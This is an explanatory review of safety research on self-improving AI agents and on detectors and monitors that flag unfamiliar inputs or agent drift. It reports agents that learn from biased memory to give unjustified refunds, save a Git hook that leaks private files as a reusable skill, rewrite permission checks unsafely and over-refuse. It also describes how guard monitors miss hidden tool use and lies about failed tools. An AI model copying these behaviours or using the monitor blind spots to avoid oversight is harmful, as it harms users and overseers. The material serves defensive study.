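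An agent can also learn from its memory to please people at someone else's expense. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases with biased records of past successes. In one, the records showed that refunds had earned high customer ratings, and an agent that was asked "What is your exchange policy?" issued a refund. In one run, the number of unsafe responses ranged from 14 out of 40 for GPT-5 to 39 out of 40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and there were none without the memories. Because the researchers wrote the records by hand, these figures measure how agents respond to a biased memory, not how often they acquire one. But in a separate simulation, an agent developed the refund habit on its own after one unjustified refund earned a high rating. A gate that used customer ratings as the task score would have favoured this change.

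The tool tests did not compare agents before and after self-improvement. In one, each agent could write a tool for a harmless task and then reuse it where a flaw would matter. On average across eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. In another, six models had to package public software projects into which the researchers had inserted malicious code. The best model refused only 7.3% of these projects. Deleting a bad tool would remove the immediate danger, but the base agent would probably accept a similar one next time.

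### What repairs and reverting restore

Shao and colleagues tried simple fixes for three of the routes. They gave an Absolute Zero model extra safety training on 1,000 examples, told SE-Agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, and told AFlow's selection step to avoid harmful answers.

| Route and measure | Before | After | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights: safe answers on HarmBench (7B general model) | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
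| Memory: malware requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow: malware requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The safety training recovered 72% of a small loss, while the two wording changes recovered 28% and 24% of much larger losses. A similar instruction helped more with outside software, raising one model's refusals of malicious projects from 7.3% to 69.0%, though the model still failed to refuse nearly a third of them.

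Clearing SE-Agent's memory would restore its 99.4% refusal rate but erase its 14-point gain in bug fixing, which amounts to seven of the 50 test problems. The reworded prompt kept all of that gain, so the operator can choose between restoring the refusal rate and keeping the gain.

Reverting AFlow's workflow is less attractive. It would lose 11.7 points on Python problems, and it could only make the agent as safe as the base agent, which refused just 36.3% of malware requests and carried out 54.4%.

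Routing only harmful requests to the base agent would keep more of the gains from self-improvement, but it requires a filter that can recognise those requests. A reliable filter could simply block them instead, which could also make the agent safer than its base version. Fallback is more useful when an operator can tell that a request is unfamiliar but not whether it is harmful.

### Harmless experience that weakens refusal

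An agent can become less safe after learning only from harmless tasks. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let seven models build memories from harmless web and household tasks, then gave them harmful requests. With Agent Workflow Memory, all seven carried out more harmful requests on all three safety benchmarks. The results were similar with ReasoningBank.

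To check whether the lessons themselves were responsible, the researchers replaced them with extra instructions of the same length. These are the percentages of 100 harmful browser tasks that agents carried out in the ReasoningBank experiment:

| Model | No memory | Harmless lessons | Longer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
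| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The longer instructions had little effect, so the content of the lessons seems to matter. One household agent had stored advice about finding objects, activating them and breaking a task into steps. When asked to light a candle and put it in a cabinet, it followed this advice and planned to do so. None of the lessons was false or dangerous in itself, but they were all about finishing tasks, with nothing about when to stop.

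The base agent sometimes appeared safe only because it failed to produce a valid plan. Zhao and colleagues reviewed the household cases in which memory turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and attributed 18% to 39% of them, depending on the model, mainly to formatting. The lessons had helped the agent produce a valid plan where output errors had previously prevented one. After reverting to the base agent, the agent would appear safe in these cases only because those errors had returned.

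Zhao and colleagues then added experience from 50 harmful tasks to the harmless lessons. Records of carrying out these tasks made the agents less safe. Records of refusing them limited the rise in harm, but the agents also completed fewer harmless tasks, which suggests over-refusal (rejecting requests they should accept). A mixture of both kinds of record gave intermediate results in the household tests.

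How much this matters depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose that stored refusals brought GPT-4o's rate of carrying out harmful requests back from 51% to 37%, but also made it reject 2% of harmless ones (the 2% is invented). If 10 requests in 1,000 were harmful, the refusals would prevent 1.4 harmful actions and cause about 20 wrong rejections, or 14 for each harmful action prevented. If 100 in 1,000 were harmful, they would prevent 14 harmful actions and cause 18 wrong rejections. Even with only 10 harmful requests in 1,000, the refusals could be worthwhile if the harm were serious enough.

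Clearing the memory would bring GPT-4o back to its original safety level without adding over-refusal, but the agent would still carry out 37% of the harmful browser tasks and would lose any useful lessons it had stored.

Doing harmless tasks first can make an agent more likely to respond safely to a harmful request. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) gave seven models up to 20 harmless tasks before a harmful request in the same session. After 20 tasks, the share of safe responses was 9 to 52 percentage points higher than at the start of a session. Llama-3.3-70B improved from 24% to 62%.

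The two findings may be compatible, because the agents in the first study saw distilled advice on how to complete tasks, while those in the second saw the earlier conversation. Sun and colleagues tested which parts of the conversation mattered. When they kept the users' requests but replaced Llama-3.3-70B's responses with unrelated text, safety rose even further, to 80%. When they kept the responses and replaced the requests, it reached only 26%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the requests, which a memory of successful procedures may leave out. Whether or not this explains the difference between the studies, researchers should test the base and self-improved agents at the same point in a session, or they may mistake the effect of recent conversation for the effect of self-improvement.

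### Unsafe successes stored as skills

An agent that has carried out a harmful request may save the method as a skill and use it again when nobody asks for harm. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks a coding agent to add a Git hook, a script that runs automatically during version control, and to save it as the standard set-up. The hook sends private configuration files to an outside address. When another user later asks only for the standard hooks, the agent installs one that leaks that user's files.

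Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of four agents, including Claude Code and Codex, with methods for creating skills. All ran on the model MiniMax-M2.7. Each of the 25 episodes had nine malicious tasks and nine related harmless ones. They then cleared everything except the skills and gave the agent three harmless tasks in a new session.

All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 caused harm there. During the learning stage, 15 combinations completed more harmless tasks than the same agent without skills, but 17 completed more malicious ones. Choosing a method only by its success on harmless tasks could therefore favour an unsafe one.

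The agents without skills did almost no harm in the new session. This was partly by design, since the researchers had checked beforehand that a clean agent handled these tasks safely. A better test replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones. Average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%, while the share of tasks completed hardly changed (52.9% against 50.1%). Most of the useful learning did not depend on the malicious tasks, so keeping them out of the agent's experience would reduce task completion much less than discarding every skill.

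An operator who reverts to an earlier version may have to go back a long way. In two combinations that the researchers studied more closely, harm in the new session was 16.0% with no malicious tasks, 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine. On these figures, a rollback that removed only the last six tasks would lower harm from 41.3% to 35.3%, still more than twice the level with no malicious tasks.

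The researchers' own repair, SafeEvolve, has a critic check each new skill and cuts or narrows unsafe passages. It also ranks skills by usefulness minus risk and retires those linked to harm. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, accepts a cut only if the skill still works on harmless tasks. Gates on stored lessons use a similar idea. The researchers compared these with other repairs on one agent, OpenClaw, averaging two skill-writing methods:

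| Repair | Harm in new session | Tasks completed in new session |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% | 52.0% |
| Same controls, usefulness only | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw (rule-based safety audit) | 4.7% | 60.0% |

SafeEvolve greatly reduced harm but lowered task completion by 12.7 points, and the variant recovered most of that loss. SecureClaw, an existing tool, completed more tasks than either, with about the same amount of harm. Each row covers 150 tasks, so harm rates of 4.0%, 4.7% and 5.3% represent six, seven and eight tasks. Judging skills only by their usefulness also cut harm by more than half, so performance signals can catch some unsafe skills, but this method left twice as much harm as SafeEvolve.

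Removing all the skills would have reduced harm to 1.3%, but it would also have lowered task completion. A second judge model scored the agent without skills at 24.0% for task completion, compared with an average of 55.3% for the two versions with skills.

None of these repairs did much to stop agents from completing openly malicious requests. OpenClaw completed 44.0% of them without skills, 70.4% with skills and 66.0% with SafeEvolve. Reverting to the version without skills would have undone the whole increase, but OpenClaw would still have completed almost half of the requests.

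### Falling back to a version that is safe

The case for fallback is stronger when the base version is known to be safe. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with small programs that correctly checked permissions before acting. Language models then repeatedly rewrote the programs to make them cheaper to run. One way to save money was to store the result of a permission check and repeat the check only when the user's access token changed.

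Such shortcuts passed every test at first. The researchers then added a rule that let someone else withdraw a permission without changing the token. Of 24 programs rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 became unsafe, while all the originals still worked correctly. In 22 of 48 longer runs, the system kept choosing an unsafe program based on scores from before the rule change, even though its archive contained a correct version.

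Rejecting bad changes was not enough either. In 14 cases under an unchanged rule, the current program and both proposed replacements failed their tests. Restoring the original program made all 14 cases safe, whereas keeping the current one left them unsafe.

Returning to the original program gives up all the savings, but an intermediate version may be safe too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tested a rollback that searched for an earlier version that could pass the current tests. The final programs were all correct and cost over 43% less to run than the originals, excluding the cost of testing. When another rule change made every stored program fail, the system had to pause until a new repair passed.

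## Benchmarks of detectors for unfamiliar text

An operator who wants to send only some requests to the base agent needs an unfamiliarity score for each request. Most detectors compute this score from the model's confidence in its output, the distance between its internal representation of the text and those of familiar texts, the probability it assigns to the text, or how much tuning has changed that probability. On easy benchmarks, several of these detectors separate familiar from unfamiliar text almost perfectly. On harder ones they do much worse, and some rank unfamiliar texts as more familiar than the familiar ones.

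### Confidence and distance

A classifier converts its logits L, one for each class, into probabilities. The simplest detector takes the highest of these probabilities as the model's confidence and flags inputs where it is low:

confidence = max_c e^(L_c) / Σ_j e^(L_j)

If the logits for three classes are 4, 1 and 0, the confidence is 0.94. If they are 10, 7 and 6, it is also 0.94, because only the differences between logits matter. The energy score keeps the information about their overall size:

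energy = −log Σ_j e^(L_j)

The energy is −4.1 in the first case and −10.1 in the second. Training tends to raise the logits of inputs that resemble the training examples, so the first input, with the higher energy, counts as less familiar.

Distance-based detectors look inside the model instead. They take the list of numbers h(x) by which the model represents a text x, and compare it with the average μ of the familiar texts. The Mahalanobis distance also allows for how much the familiar texts vary in each direction, which the covariance matrix C records:

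distance² = (h(x) − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h(x) − μ)

Suppose the familiar texts average zero on two unrelated features, with a standard deviation of 2 on the first and 0.5 on the second. A text at (3, 0) has a squared distance, scaled by each feature's variance, of 9/4 = 2.25. A text at (0, 1.5) is half as far from the average in Euclidean distance, but its scaled squared distance is 2.25/0.25 = 9 because familiar texts vary little on the second feature. If the familiar texts have class labels, the detector can compute the distance to each class and take the smallest.

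The nearest-neighbour method measures the distance from a new text to the k-th closest familiar text, usually after scaling all representations to the same length. It makes no assumption about the shape of the familiar region. For example, without scaling, if familiar texts lie at 1, 2, 9 and 10 on a single feature, a new text at 5.5 is at their average, so its Mahalanobis distance is zero. But its nearest neighbour is 3.5 away, which shows that it lies in a gap.

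*Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) tested these detectors on RoBERTa, a small text model from 2019. After the model was fine-tuned to classify texts, both distances consistently detected unfamiliar text better than confidence or energy did.

### Why raw likelihood fails

A language model gives each text a probability, or likelihood, by multiplying its probabilities for each word given the words before it:

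p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂|x₁) · … · p(x_T|x₁, …, x_{T−1})

A text's likelihood falls as it gets longer, because each extra word multiplies it by a number below 1. If the model gives each word a probability of 10%, a ten-word text has a likelihood of 10⁻¹⁰ and a hundred-word text has one of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A detector that flags texts with a low likelihood can therefore flag a long familiar text and miss a short unfamiliar one.

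Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, who used a likelihood ratio to detect questions outside MetaMath's specialty, also tested the likelihood from Llama-2 7B on its own. The familiar texts were posts from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussions. When the unfamiliar texts were short sentences about films from the SST-2 dataset, the AUROC was 0.008, meaning that the unfamiliar text got the higher likelihood in more than 99% of pairs. When the unfamiliar texts were full-length film reviews from IMDB, the AUROC was 0.755.

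Perplexity is e raised to the average negative log probability per word, so a text's length alone does not raise it. But it still depends on how predictable the language is, so a familiar proof full of rare symbols may have a higher perplexity than an unfamiliar but conventional request for a birthday message.

### Deriving the likelihood ratio

Suppose we knew how probable each text x was among familiar inputs, p_in(x), and among unfamiliar ones, p_out(x). Flagging a text adds p_in(x) to the false alarm rate and p_out(x) to the detection rate. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a detector catches the most unfamiliar inputs for a given false alarm rate if it flags the texts with the highest p_out(x)/p_in(x) first.

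For example, suppose only three texts are possible, with p_in of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and p_out of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The ratios p_out/p_in are then 0.14, 1.5 and 6. If the false alarm rate can be at most 10%, the detector should always flag the third text, which catches 60% of unfamiliar inputs. Flagging the second text half of the time would cause as many false alarms but catch only 15%.

In practice neither probability is known, so Zhang, Xiao and colleagues use two models as stand-ins. A model tuned on familiar text stands in for p_in, and the same model before tuning stands in for p_out, on the grounds that it has learned from text about almost everything. This gives the score

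S(x) = p_base(x) / p_tuned(x)

Their experiments use a pretrained base model such as Llama-2 or Mistral. They point out that using raw likelihood amounts to assuming that all strings of characters are equally likely among unfamiliar inputs. Using the base model instead assumes that these inputs are more likely to be human language than random characters.

The base model learned from text like the familiar inputs as well as from other text. This doesn't change the ranking if its distribution is p_base = a·p_in + (1 − a)·p_out, where a is the share that matches the familiar inputs and the rest matches the unfamiliar ones. Dividing by p_in gives S = a + (1 − a)·p_out/p_in, which ranks texts in the same order as the ideal ratio, p_out/p_in. The ranking can be wrong if the unfamiliar inputs that users send differ from the other text the base model learned from.

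With logarithms, the ratio becomes a subtraction: log S = log p_base − log p_tuned. These invented numbers are for a model tuned on mathematics:

| Text | log p_base | log p_tuned | log S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long mathematics solution | −180 | −120 | −60 |
| Short mathematics question | −20 | −18 | −2 |
| Short history question | −32 | −35 | +3 |

The long mathematics solution looks the least familiar of the three texts when judged by raw likelihood under the tuned model. The ratio correctly gives the history question the highest score, because it is the only text that tuning made less probable. The base model assigns it about 20 times the probability that the tuned model does (e³ ≈ 20). But the two short questions are only 5 apart on the log scale, while the long solution is 58 below the short mathematics question, because short texts have few words to contribute to the ratio.

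Both models have to process the text, but neither has to generate any. If the tuning is in a LoRA adapter, as in most of these experiments, both probabilities can be computed with a single copy of the main weights by running the text with the adapter on and then off.

### Easy and hard tests of the ratio

The ratio from Llama-2 7B reached an AUROC of 1.000 on both the SST-2 sentences and the IMDB reviews when 20 Newsgroups served as the familiar texts. Length may have helped on SST-2, because the log ratio is a sum over words. If tuning had raised the log probability of every word in any text by 0.1, a 300-word newsgroup post would score −30 and a 20-word SST-2 sentence −2. The ratio would then separate the two datasets perfectly by length alone. The result on the longer IMDB reviews suggests that the ratio reflects more than length.

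The table below gives AUROCs for harder tests with the same model. In the first three, the familiar and unfamiliar texts are user requests from one dataset but with different intents. In the other four, the familiar texts are ordinary messages and the unfamiliar ones are spam:

| Dataset | Raw likelihood | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 0.960 | 0.994 |
| SNIPS | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| CLINC150 | 0.821 | 0.917 |
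| SMS spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Enron spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| LingSpam | 0.552 | 0.967 |

The familiar requests in CLINC150 are labelled with 150 classes. The ratio doesn't use these labels, while a Mahalanobis detector that used them scored 0.982. The difference in false alarms was larger, with an FPR95 of 0.384 for the ratio and 0.092 for the Mahalanobis detector. The larger Llama-2 13B did no better, scoring 0.915.

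Raw likelihood beat the ratio clearly on SMS spam and slightly on SpamAssassin. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues explain that spammers misspell words on purpose to evade filters, and that SpamAssassin emails contain a lot of structured header data. Such text is not ordinary language, so the base model also assigns it a low probability, and the ratio partly cancels the signal. Agents may face the same problem, because much of what they read is error logs, code and tool output.

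An operator who has examples of the unfamiliar inputs can use them in the ratio. When Zhang, Xiao and colleagues replaced the base model with a second copy of the model tuned on spam, the AUROC on SMS spam rose from 0.866 to 1.000. This works for a known kind of unfamiliar input, but a model tuned on spam would be a poor substitute for the base model on other kinds.

### Questions and answers

User questions are often too short for the ratio to work well. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues therefore had the tuned model answer each question first and computed four versions of the ratio:

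- S_q uses the question alone.
- S_a uses the answer alone.
- S_{q,a} uses the question and answer together.
- S_{a|q} uses the probability of the answer given the question.

They compared MetaMath with two other specialised versions of Llama-2, one for law and one for medicine. These are the AUROCs for separating each model's own kind of question from the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ:

| Model | S_q | S_a | S_{q,a} | S_{a\|q} |
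|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-7B | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| law-chat-7B | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| medicine-chat-7B | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.35 |

A different version is best for each model. S_{a|q} worked for MetaMath but ranked most pairs backwards for the law model. On PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, its AUROC for the law model was 0.0045. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues' tables contradict their claim that S_a consistently outperforms the other versions. S_a is still the safest default, since its AUROC was at least 0.49 for every model and dataset. Finding the best version for a given model requires labelled examples of unfamiliar questions.

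Routing also takes more compute with the versions that use the answer, because the tuned model has to write a complete answer before the router can keep or discard it.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues proposed using the ratio to route flagged questions to the base models, but they did not measure whether the base models answered those questions better.

### Distances in an untuned model

Uppaal and colleagues tested whether detection needs a tuned model by measuring distances in RoBERTa before any tuning, again with 20 Newsgroups as the familiar texts. Against seven other datasets, the AUROC was at least 0.988 and usually 1.000. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar texts, the untuned model accepted none of the texts from RTE, a set of sentence pairs for testing logical inference, while the best tuned version accepted 24.8%.

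The untuned model tends to put all texts from one source into a single cluster, far from texts from other sources. Tuning the model to classify newsgroup posts by topic splits that cluster by topic, and unfamiliar texts then fall between the new clusters. With one tuning method, the AUROC on RTE fell from 0.955 after one pass through the training data to 0.919 after ten.

The results reversed when all the texts came from the same source. Uppaal and colleagues divided a collection of news articles by topic and treated some topics as unfamiliar:

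| Model | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned RoBERTa | 0.550 | 0.816 |
| RoBERTa tuned on the familiar topics | 0.877 | 0.925 |

Here the untuned model placed familiar and unfamiliar articles in the same cluster, while tuning separated the topics. Results on CLINC150 are similar. The untuned model distinguished its requests from newsgroup posts with an AUROC of 1.000, but the likelihood ratio scored only 0.917 at distinguishing its familiar requests from its unfamiliar ones.

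When text differs in subject or source, the likelihood ratio has little advantage over distances in a much smaller, untuned model. Tuning helps most with subtle differences. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), Liu and colleagues similarly found that Llama models detect unfamiliar text well without tuning, and that tuning on the familiar data can improve detection further.

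Broader benchmarks also favour simple detectors that use good representations. *NLP-ADBench* (2024) compares 19 detectors on eight text datasets and finds that applying a separate detector to a language model's representations works better than training a single system end to end. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao, 2025) finds that nearest-neighbour distance does as well as deep-learning detectors when both use such representations, and that the quality of the representations matters a great deal. But *TAD-Bench* (2025) notes that no single method in *NLP-ADBench* was best on every dataset, so an operator still has to choose a detector for the inputs at hand.

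### Scores inflated by length, and scores that run backwards

Differences in text length can ruin the results of raw likelihood and inflate those of other detectors. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, compared detectors before and after matching the lengths of familiar and unfamiliar texts. After matching, the AUROC of an adapted version of D²HScore, a method designed to find errors in generated answers, fell from 0.919 to 0.530 on spam and from 0.836 to 0.455 on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The detector had mostly been picking up length. Other detectors performed about as well after matching, and some improved.

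Length matching left only 30% of the spam data in the evaluation of Saghir's distance score, so the matched results describe only texts of the lengths that spam and ordinary messages share. An operator whose unfamiliar inputs are shorter or longer than usual could still use length to detect them.

Saghir also found that a distance score tended to rate unfamiliar texts as more familiar than the familiar ones. The score tracks how a text's representation changes from layer to layer in Qwen3-0.6B and measures how far this pattern is from that of familiar texts. With ordinary tweets as the familiar texts and hate speech as the unfamiliar ones, its AUROC was 0.444 after length matching, below the chance level of 0.5. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same features, so the features contained useful information.

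The explanation lies in how the average squared distance of a group breaks down:

average squared distance = squared distance of the group's centre + spread around that centre

Suppose familiar texts lie at −4, −2, 2 and 4 on one feature, so their centre is 0, and unfamiliar texts lie at 1 and 1.5. The unfamiliar texts' centre is 1.25, which is farther from 0. But the familiar texts' average squared distance from 0 is 10, all of it due to spread, while the unfamiliar texts' average is only about 1.6. Every unfamiliar text is closer to 0 than every familiar one, so the AUROC is zero. Hate speech showed a milder version of this pattern, with a centre farther from the reference but a tighter spread.

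When Saghir equalised the spreads, the AUROC for hate speech rose from 0.444 to 0.545, but the AUROC for spam fell from 0.742 to 0.636, because the unfamiliar texts' wider spread had been helping the detector on spam. Adjusting for spread therefore does not always improve detection. Reversing the score would help with hate speech, but an operator needs labelled examples to know when to reverse it.

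Backward rankings also appeared with toxic comments and ironic tweets. Across ten other datasets, five AUROCs were clearly above chance and five were inconclusive. All the models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and the unfamiliar texts were often toxic or ironic versions of the familiar ones rather than new kinds of task.

### Detectors alongside a safety classifier

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors can catch failures that nobody anticipated. For their benchmark, MOOD, they trained a guard model (a classifier that labels conversations safe or unsafe) on a deliberately narrow set of examples, then tested it on seven kinds of misbehaviour missing from that set. This meant they didn't have to find failures that existing guard models have never seen, which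 is difficult.

They added an unfamiliarity score to the guard's score, with a weight chosen without using any of the unfamiliar test sets. Perplexity came from a model tuned on the safe conversations, and Mahalanobis distance from the guard's own internal representations. The table shows the percentage of unsafe conversations caught by guards based on Gemma 2 9B, at thresholds that flag 1% of familiar safe conversations:

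| Kind of misbehaviour | Guard alone | Guard with both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Complying with jailbreaks | 46.3 | 70.0 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 51.4 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 59.9 |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7 | 89.7 |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0 | 0.6 |

Feng and colleagues report that the average rose from 38.8% to 45.7%. This average includes familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, of which the guard already caught about 91%. Over the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, it rose from 31.3% to 39.2%. In a separate comparison of Qwen2.5 models, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard with a detector did at least as well as a guard 20 times its size without one.

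The failures that the monitors missed are the most relevant to agents, since they involve tools and code. Perplexity depends on the average surprise per word (negative log probability), so a few odd words barely change it. Suppose that in a 500-word conversation, ten words in which the assistant lies about a failed tool call have 10 units of surprise each, and the other words average 2. The average for the whole conversation is then only 2.16. Mahalanobis distance did slightly better than perplexity here, but the guard using it still caught only 8.5% of hidden tool use.

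Feng and colleagues also translated harmless conversations into Swahili to see how many the monitors would flag. The guard alone flagged none. Adding perplexity raised this to 10.9%, and adding Mahalanobis distance raised it to 98.4%. A router with the Mahalanobis detector would send nearly every Swahili conversation to the base agent, whether or not tuning had affected the agent's Swahili.

Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's familiar examples cut the false alarms to 7.6% without lowering the average share of unsafe conversations caught. The operator of a self-improved agent could likewise add a new kind of input to the familiar examples after checking that the agent handles it well. The first users to send each new kind would still trigger false alarms.

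### Reward models under shift

Some self-improving agents learn from a reward model, which scores answers for qualities such as helpfulness. If the reward model scores unfamiliar answers wrongly, the agent may learn the wrong behavior. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that reinforcement learning makes this likely, because the agent's answers gradually move away from those the reward model was trained on, which can make its scores less reliable or easier to exploit. The survey recommends watching for answers that earn unusually high rewards but do poorly on independent checks.

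LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, measured the effect of translation on a reward model trained on English. The model had to pick the better of two summaries, so guessing would be right half of the time. They translated the source texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and tried to detect the change with the energy score:

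| What they translated | Accuracy | AUROC of energy score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3% | – |
| Source texts | 70.3% | 0.63 |
| Summaries | 65.7% | 0.73 |
| Both | 64.4% | 0.77 |

The changes that did more damage were also easier to detect, which is what a fallback system needs. But even the best AUROC was low for a shift as obvious as a change of language. The energy score uses only the reward model's output. LeVine and colleagues chose it partly because many operators have no access to a model's internal representations or training data.

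A reward model can also fail on new datasets in the language it was trained on. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models with about 8 billion parameters on preference labels from a much smaller model. This setup resembles self-improvement with an imperfect judge. The larger models often did better than the smaller one on new examples from the same dataset, but the gain did not always carry over to other datasets about the same quality, such as helpfulness.

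Le and colleagues' ANCHOR method penalises changes to a model's internal representations to preserve its general abilities. It was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons but didn't always prevent losses. One Qwen-based model, trained on the helpfulness dataset HelpSteer3, beat its teacher on that dataset by 0.33 points. It also beat the teacher by 4.69 points on a second helpfulness dataset, but fell 2.61 points short on a third. The second and third datasets were both unfamiliar to the model, so a detector that flagged all unfamiliar datasets would have been wrong about one of them.

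### Reinforcement learning and unchanged weights

The likelihood ratio depends on whether the tuned model has learned what familiar text looks like. Supervised fine-tuning teaches this fairly directly, because it makes the training text more probable. Reinforcement learning usually makes rewarded answers more probable but doesn't train the model to predict the questions. After reinforcement learning, a ratio computed from the question alone may therefore carry little information about which questions the model trained on.

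A ratio computed from the answer would measure how much training changed the answer, not how familiar the question is. Suppose the base model answers one practice problem correctly 95% of the time and another 10% of the time, and reinforcement learning raises these rates to 99% and 90%. For the correct answers, S is 0.96 on the first problem and 0.11 on the second. Both problems are familiar, but the first looks much less so because the model had little left to learn. Falling back to the base model on the first problem would do little harm, since the base model almost always gets it right too.

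The signal from the ratio S may also be weak. The average of log S over the tuned model's own answers to a question is minus the KL divergence between the tuned and base models on that question. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning tends to keep this divergence small, so the average tends to stay close to zero.

Preference tuning gives the ratio yet another meaning. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, studied models tuned on pairs of better and worse answers. In such a model, the quantity

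β · log[p_tuned(a|q) / p_base(a|q)]

acts as a reward for answer a to question q, where β is a fixed positive number. This is −β times log S_{a|q}, so a high S can mean that the model has learned to consider an answer bad, even if the question is familiar.

Razin and colleagues compared this implicit reward with ordinary reward models, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The implicit reward depended more on the exact words of an answer. It was usually less accurate at ranking paraphrased or translated answers, but did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. If the same sensitivity affects detection, rewording a familiar answer could make it look unfamiliar. The experiments tested only how well the reward ranks answers. Nobody seems to have published a test of the ratio as a detector of unfamiliar inputs for a model tuned by reinforcement learning.

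If an agent changes only its harness, its weights stay the same, so the two probabilities are equal and the ratio S is 1 for every text. One possible substitute is to compute the probability of a request twice, once with the original instructions and memory in the prompt and once with the new ones. A memory full of lessons about online shopping should make a shopping request more probable. This method also appears to be untested, and general lessons such as "check the output before finishing" might barely change the probabilities.

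Distances in an untuned model don't have this problem. An operator could save the agent's practice tasks and measure how far each new request is from them in that model, however the agent had changed itself. Uppaal and colleagues' results suggest that this would work well for a new subject but poorly for a new kind of task within the same subject. It would probably also miss changes like the renamed commands in ALFWorld, where almost all the text stayed the same.

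## Tests of detectors that watch an agent at work

A detector that only compares each new request with an agent's practice tasks can't catch problems that arise later. A request to fix a bug may look familiar, yet by the tenth step the agent may be editing the wrong file after several failed attempts. Researchers have therefore built detectors that score an agent's steps while it works.

### How a familiar task becomes unfamiliar

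Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, measured how far coding agents trained to imitate Claude 3.7 Sonnet drifted from it during a task. They ran the imitators and Claude 50 times each on ten bug-fixing problems and compared their histories turn by turn. The gap between the imitators and Claude dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept growing, while different sets of Claude's own runs stayed close together. The problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so a check on the first input would have found little unusual.

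An agent's mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to keep a running total, looking up and adding one number per turn. The models carried out the hundredth step less accurately when the researchers inserted more wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason before answering largely avoided it.

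A base agent that takes over at the tenth step has to continue from a history it didn't write. Lauffer and colleagues had Claude take over from a weaker model at a random point in the first 30 turns, after converting the history to Claude's format. These runs solved 62.3% of problems, compared with 36% for the weaker model alone. Handing over partway can work, but Claude was much stronger than the model it replaced, and the problems came from Claude's own earlier runs. A base agent may not be stronger than the improved version it replaces.

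### Adding up small surprises

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built a monitor that learns only from healthy runs. It follows three channels: the text of each step, the model's uncertainty about its words, and facts about the action, such as which tool the agent used and whether that tool returned an error. For each channel, small recurrent networks predict the next step. Their internal connections are random and fixed, so training only solves for a linear output layer, which takes 1.7 seconds.

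The surprise at step t is the largest squared prediction error among the channel's features, after dividing each error by its usual size σ in healthy runs:

q_t = max_d [(predicted_d − actual_d) / σ_d]²

The monitor averages this over several networks. Healthy runs contain the occasional surprising step, while a slow drift may never produce a very surprising one. Dubey therefore uses CUSUM (cumulative sum), a method that E. S. Page published in 1954:

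S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − κ)

Here z_t is the surprise on a standard scale, and κ is an allowance that the monitor subtracts at every step. The total S grows only while the surprise exceeds κ, and it can't fall below zero, so a long quiet stretch doesn't offset later trouble. The monitor raises an alarm when S passes a threshold θ. These invented runs use κ = 0.5 and θ = 3:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
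|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting run, surprise | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Drifting run, total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Run with one odd step, surprise | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Run with one odd step, total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

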